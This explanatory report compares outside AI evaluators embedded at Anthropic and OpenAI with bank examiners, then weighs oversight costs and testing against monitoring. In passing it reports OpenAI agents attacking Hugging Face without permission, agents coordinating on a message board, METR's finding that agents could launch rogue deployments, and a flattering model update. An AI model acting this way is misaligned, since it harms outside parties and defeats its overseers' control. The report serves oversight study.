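The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test inside OpenAI that no outsider could see. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators are the closest AI equivalent of resident bank examiners, though they are there by invitation. The most important finding so far is METR's estimate, in November 2026, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR also found that Anthropic had been less sure in private than in public that the speed-up was still small. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

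Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using it internally for months. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model reveals little about these. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, had an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator itself. The Hugging Face case still supports the conclusion.

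### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Anthropic announced on October 15 that a METR team had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

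The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, adds that they have almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

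METR previously had weaker terms, which three of its researchers describe in a review of one part of Anthropic's August risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The researchers saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. The agreements that followed are narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, the company named four assessors, each with a separate task:

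- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size of the team as six and the length of the work as four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities.
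- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main readers are OpenAI's researchers. This seems "a lot like" contract work to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

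Critics' main complaint is that the assessors can't talk freely to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

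Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This is a serious gap, because an internal-only model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and under these terms Transluce could have studied that model but not published its findings. OpenAI's board would still have learned of the findings, because the safety committee of its foundation's board gets the full report.

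### Next to a bank examiner's powers

| | Resident bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Federal law | Company's agreement | Company's agreement | Company's agreement |
| Length | No end date | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| What they can examine | The whole bank and its affiliates | Nearly what the company's own risk team can | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A few models, selected tests and past transcripts |
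| What the public learns | Very little, as ratings are confidential | Risk assessments, with some redactions | Two reports, with some redactions | One report, on released models only |

A bank can't end its examinations because it dislikes the results, and its supervisor can order it to change. Embedded evaluators can't order a company to change or stop it from ending their work. Transluce has to ask OpenAI for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

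Bank examiners have less freedom than embedded evaluators in that they can't publish their ratings, but they can take the full evidence to an agency with legal powers. Embedded evaluators can put pressure on a company mainly by publishing, so a redaction weakens their influence more than it would weaken an examiner's.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The largest published result of this kind of access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on new AI. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, and they held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which METR needed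 mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic gave METR figures on each stage of training, the computing power used, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and its forecasts for a future model. METR also saw staffing data and employee surveys, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The work began two months before Anthropic announced the new terms, so it is only partly a test of them.

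METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It compares how quickly the score rose in two periods:

speed-up = monthly rise since October 2025 ÷ monthly rise before October 2025

The result was 1.9, so 12 months of recent progress equalled about 23 months at the old pace. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

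| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same question under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index scores with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would probably make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. These figures mostly concern tasks with clear right answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

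METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

### What access added to the public figures

Outsiders already had some evidence of a speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7 with an earlier model, and that adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. The increase matters, though it looks small, because with public models alone one could still argue that a single unusually good model, Mythos, explained the jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend.

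METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. This finding could matter more than the 1.9 because it concerns future progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information and METR to disclose that information had been removed. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers.

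This concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research could help its competitors do the same. But withholding that account leaves outsiders unable to check the most important part of the work. METR listed which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds are missing.

### What Anthropic had said in August

Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times, a figure the company thought was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic added a caveat in the private version, which it left out of the public one, that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

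Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". So METR judged that the public report had understated the acceleration, although Anthropic's sentence was consistent with its own best estimate.

METR's later estimate of "about twice as fast" does not by itself prove the August statement wrong, because the two figures measure different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) makes clear that Anthropic was comparing its research with what it could do without AI, while METR was comparing the recent pace of improvement with an earlier pace. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI would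 then make progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), which is still less than 2. The private report itself is therefore the stronger evidence of understatement.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

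This resembles an examiner finding that a bank privately expects larger loan losses than it has reported. The examiner can make the bank correct its Call Report, but METR could only publish its disagreement.

METR had also found problems in an earlier risk report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR considered too small and too crudely worded to show much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but accepted its conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

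### Agents inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI internally.

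METR considered what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments between mid-February and mid-March 2026, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about four months after the assessment period ended. They attacked without permission, so METR seems to have been worried about roughly the right thing, although this was not quite a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started the agents itself. But METR's report was a general warning and did not identify the test in which the problem arose.

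The four companies had no right to approve the report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could still influence it. Any company could withdraw before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have disclosed the withdrawal to the public, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions.

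METR has also worked inside companies on narrower questions. METR (2026) reported in March that a tester it placed at Anthropic for three weeks had found weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring, and that Anthropic had fixed some of them.

There have been too few exercises to show what share of a company's problems an embedded evaluator would find. METR carried out nearly all of them, so it is also hard to separate the value of access from METR's skill. OpenAI's new agreements might help a little, because both METR and Apollo will be looking for misbehaviour in training. If they examine the same training run separately, the overlap between their findings would give a rough idea of how much each misses.

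### Whether METR is independent enough

Critics of bank supervision worry that examiners come to see things as the bank does. Gyges thinks METR has had this problem from the start, and argued in September that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and authority.

Some of the evidence on independence comes from METR itself, which says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

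METR also accepts free use of AI models, which Gyges notes can be worth millions of dollars. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The money for that programme came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. In August, a month before Gyges wrote, METR's *Updates* listed commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months, though how much this helps depends on who the donors are.

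METR's own account of the Frontier Risk Report is more damaging than any of this because it describes actual effects on the work. METR says that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced how it designed the project and which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR disclosed these effects, which a less honest evaluator would not have done, and it stands by its conclusions.

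On the other hand, METR has twice said publicly that something in Anthropic's risk reports was inadequate, and a captured evaluator would probably have been gentler. But neither finding did Anthropic much harm, since METR agreed both times that the risk of catastrophe was low. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had also named AI-driven acceleration as a leading concern in September, so the November estimate supported what he was already saying. A finding that gave Anthropic reason to cancel a release would be a harder test of METR's independence.

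The criticism about staff is hard to dispute. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took roughly 140 working days in total, less than half the average Italian inspectors spend at one small cooperative bank. That may be enough to answer a single question with the company's help, but not to monitor the company's daily activity.

Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Some people want the law to require embedded evaluators, which would address this directly. But overseers with legal powers may still fail to use them in time, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did.

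Neither METR nor Anthropic seems to have answered Gyges point by point. In its October announcement, Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of that information could help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the information and share their reasoning. METR takes no payment, but any evaluator inside Anthropic still depends on the company for access.

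In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists don't have to trust their judgment. Outsiders could then tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing the friendly one.

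This is a good answer for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, where METR published much of what it found. It works less well for the November assessment, because other researchers can reanalyse the benchmark scores but have to take METR's word for most of the evidence it found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are significantly uncertain about it.

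## Staffing and budget figures: what each kind of oversight costs

Examining banks is expensive because it takes thousands of people. The OCC alone spent about $1.16 billion on supervision in its 2025 fiscal year. Examining a bank that is already in trouble probably pays for itself many times over, but it is much less clear that examining a top-rated bank does. For AI, some staffing figures are public, but nobody can yet reliably estimate the dollar value of the harm that an evaluation or a monitor prevents.

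### What the bank agencies spend

Correia and colleagues cite Baer's 2024 estimate that the OCC had over 3,000 full-time examiners and the Federal Reserve more than 2,300. The FDIC had roughly 6,300 employees but does not disclose how many are examiners. The agencies' budgets cover different things, so adding them up would not give the cost of examining banks.

| Figure | Amount | What it includes |
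|---|---|---|
| OCC, supervision, fiscal year 2025 | $1.16 billion | All supervision, but not rule-writing or the chartering of new banks |
| FDIC, ongoing operations, proposed for 2026 | $2.29 billion | The agency's regular work, but not its receivership budget for failed banks or its inspector general |
| Federal Reserve, supervision and regulation, 2017 | $1.6 billion | Operating expenses for both supervising banks and regulating them |

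The OCC's 2025 budget of $1.30 billion works out to about $374,000 for each of its 3,482 staff, including the cost of offices, computers and managers. At 1,900 working hours a year, that is roughly $200 an hour.

The median examination lasts 24 days, or 43 days at a bank in its last year before failure, according to Correia and colleagues. Estimating what an examination costs also requires a guess about the size of the team, because these figures cover only duration.

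Most of the money goes to staff. The FDIC planned to spend $1.50 billion on pay in 2026 and only $68 million on travel, about 3 percent of its ongoing budget. An agency that replaced visits with remote examinations would therefore save little unless those examinations also took fewer hours.

Banks pay for the OCC through fees that depend on their size and risk. The agency cut its rates in September 2025 and kept most of them unchanged for 2026, according to its *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments*. These fees leave out what banks spend on their own staff and systems to satisfy examiners. The economists Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend found that more supervision makes a bank more likely to have unusually high running costs, which suggests that this added cost is real but doesn't show how large it is in dollars.

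Off-site models need far fewer people, because one model can score every bank that files a Call Report. The OCC's budget doesn't list them separately, but even 50 full-time staff would cost only about $19 million a year at the agency's average cost per employee, under 2 percent of its spending on supervision. This estimate excludes the cost of the examiners and reports already in place, and banks pay to prepare the reports.

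### How supervisors divide their hours

When supervisors spend more time at one bank, they have less for the others. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) uses this trade-off to work out which banks Federal Reserve supervisors care about most. Its data cover the hours supervisors spent on about 770 bank holding companies, all with at least $1 billion in assets, between 1998 and 2014.

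The average company received about 1,500 hours of supervision a year, and those with under $10 billion in assets averaged about a fifth of that. These figures leave out the hours that other agencies spent examining the companies' banks.

The economists assumed that supervisors in each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts have a fixed number of hours and divide them to make this sum as small as possible:

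w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is a bank's chance of getting into distress the following year, which falls as supervisors spend more time there, and w is the weight they give to that bank. If they have divided their hours in the best way, they cannot gain by moving an hour from one bank to another. So for every bank in the district:

w × (fall in p from one more hour) = value of an hour

Suppose one more hour of supervision would reduce the chance of distress twice as much at Bank A as at Bank B, but supervisors leave their hours as they are. They must then give distress at Bank B twice the weight. The economists could see the hours and estimate their effect, so they could calculate the weights.

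Because supervisors spend more time at weak banks, Eisenbach and colleagues looked for extra hours that had nothing to do with a bank's own condition. They used three sources:

- **Workload elsewhere.** A bank gets less attention when other banks in its district need more.
- **Rank in the district.** The largest banks in a district get more attention than banks of the same size elsewhere.
- **The examination calendar.** Many small, sound companies need an examination only every second year, so their hours rise and fall on a timetable.

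All three gave broadly similar results. Doubling a company's hours reduced its chance of severe stress (failure or a rating of 4 or 5) in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, against an average of 5.3 percent.

The estimate for failure alone is harder to believe. It implies that doubling the hours would reduce the chance of failure by about one percentage point, but the average chance was only 0.5 percent. The estimate can therefore be right only for small changes in hours, if at all.

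### What the hours imply

A company 10 percent larger than another needs only about 6 percent more hours of supervision for the same result. Yet supervisors spent hours almost in proportion to size, which implies that they worry more about one large failure than about several small ones with the same total assets. This is reasonable, since a large failure can spread to other banks.

After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervision staff by about half. Supervisory hours at companies with over $10 billion in assets rose by roughly 90 percent, while hours at smaller ones fell by over 20 percent. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that this shift lowered risk at large companies by less than it raised risk at small ones, so the average company became riskier. If supervisors had already had their 2014 hours in 2007, distress would have been about 10 percent lower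 during the crisis and just after it.

Companies rated 4 or 5 received more than three times as many hours as those rated 1. The economists estimate that minimising distress would have required giving them even more. Supervisors may have overestimated the small risk at sound banks or underestimated the larger risk at weak ones, but they also have to follow rules about how often to examine sound banks. The weights reflect legal duties and mistakes as well as what supervisors want, so a low weight on weak banks does not prove bad judgment.

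Eisenbach and colleagues also made a rough estimate of whether more supervision would be worth its cost. They estimated that 1 percent more hours would reduce the chance of failure by 0.012 percentage points. They assumed that a failure destroys 12 percent of a company's assets, and applied this to the $19 trillion of assets under Federal Reserve supervision in 2017:

benefit = 0.00012 × 0.12 × $19 trillion ≈ $270 million

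The extra hours would cost the Federal Reserve $16 million. The total would be $47 million if the FDIC and OCC also raised their budgets by 1 percent. Even a fifth of the estimated benefit would therefore exceed the cost.

The calculation could be off by that much because it depends on the doubtful estimate for failures and applies it equally to every dollar of assets. Much of the $19 trillion belongs to very large companies, and only one company ranked among the largest in its district failed during the period studied. The calculation also ignores banks' compliance costs and any loans that stricter supervision prevents. It supports modest increases in supervisory staff for small and medium-sized banks better than it supports any particular budget for supervising the largest.

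### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

US agencies have been moving in the opposite direction. The table shows the main reductions in staff.

| Agency | Before | After | Who the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | 3,610 in fiscal year 2024 | 2,767 in fiscal year 2026 (estimate) | All staff |
| FDIC | 6,723 positions in 2025 | 5,386 positions in 2026 | All staff except the inspector general's office |
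| Federal Reserve | About 500 in 2025 | About 350 by the end of 2026 | The supervision division in Washington only |

Baer's 2024 count of examiners is out of date, because the OCC now expects its entire staff to be smaller than that number. The agency first planned a deeper cut, to 2,571 staff, according to its budget for fiscal year 2026. In June 2026 it offered staff buyouts ahead of another round of reductions, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OCC Preparing for New Round of Job Cuts as Top Officials Depart* (2026).

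Only 328 of the 1,337 positions lost at the FDIC belonged to examiners, according to Banking Dive. The agency will still have 13 percent fewer of the examiners who assess banks' financial risks. Hill (2025), the agency's head, said in *2026 FDIC Operating Budget* that a review had found places to reduce staff without harming its core work.

The Federal Reserve's cut does not apply to the examiners employed by its 12 regional banks. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, wanted to make the cut mostly through retirements and voluntary departures, Banking Dive reports. Michael Barr, who led the review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, objected that the cut would slow supervisors' response to risks, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025). He said the Federal Reserve had needed nearly a decade to build up its supervisory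 staff. The cut could also weaken off-site monitoring, because staff in Washington used the model that flagged Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity.

The agencies have also reduced what examiners must do. In January 2026, the OCC stopped requiring certain tasks at community banks. Some of them, such as testing compliance with flood insurance rules, have little to do with whether a bank will fail. OCC (2026) guidance also lets examiners decide how often to review a community bank's local lending record.

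The OCC also dropped requirements that were more closely related to the causes of past failures. It had required examiners to follow up unresolved findings every quarter unless a manager approved another timetable, and to examine banks with significant trading or derivatives activity every year. Examiners can still do both, and the OCC expects them to follow up "at appropriate times", but a fixed deadline makes it harder for a busy examiner to put off an awkward conversation. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which were much larger and not supervised by the OCC, both failed with important findings still open.

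At the Federal Reserve, Bowman also plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, according to Berry. None of these changes has been in place long enough to show up in failure rates, because banks that lend too freely often take several years to fail.

### When an examination pays for itself

Consider a bank with $1 billion in assets. Correia and colleagues found that the FDIC loses 23 cents on average for each dollar of a failed bank's assets, so this bank's failure would cost the insurer about $230 million. Suppose that five examiners spend 24 eight-hour days on an examination. At $200 an hour, their 960 hours cost $192,000. The examination pays for itself if it reduces the chance of failure by at least:

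$192,000 ÷ $230 million ≈ 0.083 percentage points

How demanding this is depends on how likely the bank was to fail. Across all banks in Correia and colleagues' data, the chance of failure was about 0.29 percent a year. Over three years, it was 6 percent for banks rated 4 and 30 percent for banks rated 5. Banks rated 5 were more than 80 times as likely to fail as banks rated 1. The table shows these chances as rough yearly figures, with an assumed 43-day examination, costing $344,000, for the two weakest kinds of bank.

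| Bank | Chance of failure in a year | Expected loss to the insurer | Share of failures an examination must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 1 | Under 0.13% | Under $290,000 | Two-thirds or more |
| Average | 0.29% | $667,000 | 29% |
| Rated 4 | 2% | $4.6 million | 7.5% |
| Rated 5 | 11% | $25 million | 1.4% |

To cover its cost, an examination has to prevent only about one failure in 70 at a bank rated 5, but most failures at a bank rated 1. This supports the agencies' practice of examining weak banks more often and small, sound banks less often. If the average bank were examined every 18 months and the benefit lasted that long, the share of failures that examinations must prevent to cover their cost would fall from 29 to 19 percent.

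The low failure rate among top-rated banks comes from a system in which examiners keep checking them, and examiners have to visit a bank to find out that it deserves a 1. The low rate therefore doesn't show that agencies could safely stop visiting these banks.

The cost of an examination is uncertain too. If five examiners stayed for 66 days, like the average Italian team, the examination would cost about $530,000 and would have to prevent almost 80 percent of failures at an average bank to justify that cost.

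The insurer's loss is also only a rough measure of the harm. It includes money the bank had already lost on bad loans, which an examiner could not have recovered by keeping the bank open. It leaves out losses to borrowers, shareholders and uninsured depositors. Examinations can also save money by reducing the losses when a bank does fail, as strict supervision seems to have done after 2008, though it also reduced lending.

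### What AI oversight costs

The main outside evaluators of AI are much smaller than bank agencies. METR has a staff of about 35, roughly half the number of examiners the OCC once had at JPMorgan alone. The table estimates the costs of several pieces of work by assuming that everyone worked full time at the same rate of $200 an hour.

| Work | Staff time | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic | 140 working days | $220,000 |
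| Inspection of a small Italian bank | 330 working days | $530,000 |
| Apollo Research's work at OpenAI | Six people for four months | $760,000 |
| OCC's resident team at JPMorgan in 2012 | 65 people for a year | $25 million |
| Portugal's 2013 inspection of eight banking groups | 153,000 hours | $31 million |

The AI figures are probably too low. AI researchers may cost more than bank examiners, and the table leaves out computing. METR's free use of AI models can be worth millions of dollars, by Gyges's account, so computing could easily cost more than staff. The table also leaves out the time a company's employees spend answering questions.

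The cost of government testing is harder to estimate. The US centre publishes the number of evaluations it has done, but a few hours of automated tests and months of expert work could each count as one evaluation.

The cost of monitoring depends heavily on false alarms. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, people spent about 500 hours reading flagged conversations and found 95 harmful ones. At $200 an hour, that cost $100,000, or about $1,050 per harmful conversation. When a second model filtered the flags first, people needed less than 10 hours to find 90 harmful conversations, at about $21 each. A developer would usually want the second model even if it missed a few cases, because it saves so much money.

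The models themselves also use computing power:

overhead ≈ share of text read × (monitor's computing per word ÷ main model's computing per word)

If a small classifier needs 2 percent as much computing per word as the main model and reads everything, it adds 2 percent to the computing bill. If a second monitor as large as the main model then reads the 0.1 percent of conversations that the classifier flags, it adds only another 0.1 percent. But in Anthropic's search of its old transcripts, the first stage flagged 1.9 percent. At that rate, the second monitor would cost almost as much as the first, so loose flagging wastes computing as well as people's time.

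Testing before release can also delay a launch. The US government's voluntary process can take up to 30 days. During a delay, the developer loses the extra profit the new model would have earned, which is less than the model's total revenue because customers can keep using the old one. Customers also wait longer for the new model's improvements. An evaluator's budget includes neither loss, and for a popular model they could be far larger than the cost of the tests.

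### The numbers missing for AI

A break-even calculation for AI would need the same four numbers as the one for banks, but only one of them, the cost of oversight, is even roughly available.

| Number needed | For banks | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of oversight | Agency budgets and working hours | Staff time for a few projects, with little on computing or delay |
| Loss when something goes wrong | 23% of assets, on average | No common measure, as harms range from flattery to break-ins |
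| Chance of it going wrong | About 550 failures among 10,000 banks from 2000 to 2023 | A few published incidents, with no reliable count of the rest |
| Effect of oversight on that chance | Several natural experiments, with uncertain results | No comparable estimate |

Companies could supply some of this by publishing how many hours their staff spend reviewing flags, how much computing their monitors use and how long tests delay each release. If they also logged incidents in a standard way, with an estimate of the damage, outsiders could begin to work out typical losses.

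For now, we can only calculate how large a benefit would justify the cost of oversight. Apollo's $760,000 of work at OpenAI would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a $76 million incident by one percentage point, or the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by a little under one in a million. No existing data can settle whether an evaluation achieves either reduction. The banking calculation depends less on guesswork because hundreds of banks have failed and the insurer recorded the cost of each failure.

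## Arguments for dividing AI oversight between testing and monitoring

Bank supervision offers good evidence that overseers need access to a company's internal records, but much weaker evidence on how AI overseers should split their effort between testing before release and monitoring in use. Testing is most valuable when the harm would be fast or permanent, and monitoring when a problem appears only in real use. Some people would instead give public supervisors wide powers over the whole company, or use monitoring data to decide what inspectors examine. The laws passed so far mostly leave testing and monitoring to the companies and require them to report some results.

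### How well the banking comparison holds

AI companies resemble large banks in several ways that matter for oversight. Overseers' information about them goes out of date, as a bank's rating does within about two quarters. The companies know far more about their own risks than outsiders do, and they decide much of what to report. Their products are hard to understand, even for the people who build them.

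Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, puts the number of frontier developers, meaning those with the most capable models, at roughly five. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Close supervision of five AI companies would therefore not be unusually ambitious.

The differences are at least as important. AI has no equivalent of the Call Report, and developers run different tests on different dates and describe the results in their own way. California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring a regular return. Under it, large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. But each developer decides how to make the assessment, so nobody can compare the summaries the way the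 OCC compares banks.

Because AI companies do not report on a common form, AI oversight also loses one benefit of inspection. When bank examiners find a hidden loss, the bank corrects its accounts, and the next off-site forecast improves. An evaluator who finds a mistake in an AI company's risk report has no shared record to correct.

AI also lacks an agreed measure of soundness like a bank's capital. Bank examiners may disagree about a loan, but they rarely disagree widely about capital. Khan notes that the AI field has no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis.

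A statistical model also has to be fitted to past failures. Cole and Gunther thought 50 to 100 bank failures were necessary. Only a few serious AI incidents are well documented, and they differ greatly from one another, so a model fitted to them would mostly reflect the peculiarities of those cases.

Harm from AI may also happen faster or be harder to repair. Most banks weaken over several years, and when one fails, the insurer can give depositors their money back. OpenAI's agents finished their attack on Hugging Face several days before OpenAI knew about it. That attack did limited damage, but no insurer could reverse the release of a dangerous virus that someone designed with a model's help.

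Banking has no counterpart to a model with public weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy the model and run it privately. The developer can't recall the copies or see what people do with them.

| Banking result | How well it carries over to AI |
|---|---|
| Inspectors find problems that a company's reports leave out | Fairly well, since METR found differences between Anthropic's private and public risk reports |
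| Companies improve mainly what they know inspectors will examine | Probably well, because it depends on incentives that AI companies share |
| A recent examination stays accurate for about two quarters | Poorly, because a developer can change a model in a day |
| A simple off-site model forecasts failures about as well as a recent examination | Poorly, without standard data or enough failures |
| Examining a weak bank pays for itself | Unknown, because nobody has reliable figures for losses from AI |

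### Testing first, because some harms are permanent

The case for putting most effort into tests before release depends on how much harm happens before a monitor stops it. If H is the harm a dangerous model would do with no oversight, then:

harm prevented by testing = d × H

harm prevented by monitoring = m × (1 − s) × H

Here d is the chance that a test catches the danger, m is the chance that monitoring catches it, and s is the share of the harm already done by the time someone acts. Suppose a test catches 40 percent of dangerous models and monitoring catches 90 percent. Monitoring then prevents more harm than testing if s is below about 56 percent (1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.9). These detection rates are invented, but they show that testing can prevent more harm than monitoring even when it catches far fewer dangerous models, if enough of the harm is done before anyone acts.

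OpenAI reversed its flattering 2025 update within days of releasing it, so s was probably small for most people. For a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, s could be close to 1. If the model's weights are public, the developer can't prevent harm by monitoring, so a test before release is the last chance to stop it.

The weakness of this position is that testing at release may be too late. A test tied to release would not have covered the internal model behind the attack on Hugging Face. Overseers could require tests before a company's own staff use a model, as OpenAI now does for alignment, but these would still miss dangers that arise during training or during the dangerous-capability tests themselves.

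Frequent updates also complicate testing. If every small change requires a new test, developers will make fewer improvements, including safety improvements. If only large changes require one, someone has to decide what counts as large, and even an unchanged model can become much more dangerous when it is given a new tool.

### Monitoring first, because use reveals what tests miss

Real use involves far more interactions than any test, so it reveals failures too rare for testers to see. Users also do things no tester thought of. Monitoring doesn't delay a launch, and it still works when a developer adds a tool or changes a model's instructions.

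Many serious incidents have warning signs that monitoring can detect, which weakens the objection that it finds harm only after it has begun. A monitor led OpenAI's staff to the agents' message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but no rule required anyone to stop the test.

A bill introduced in the House in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order would work only on copies that the company controls. Khan similarly argues that incident reporting exempts open models in practice, because it assumes that the developer can see how people use its model.

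Reporting rules also need a definition of an incident. Khan cites the discouraging precedent of a law Congress passed in 2022 to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyberattacks. Four years later, the government still had not settled which attacks they must report. An agency receives thousands of trivial reports if the definition is too broad, but with one that is too narrow it may never hear about a near miss like the message board.

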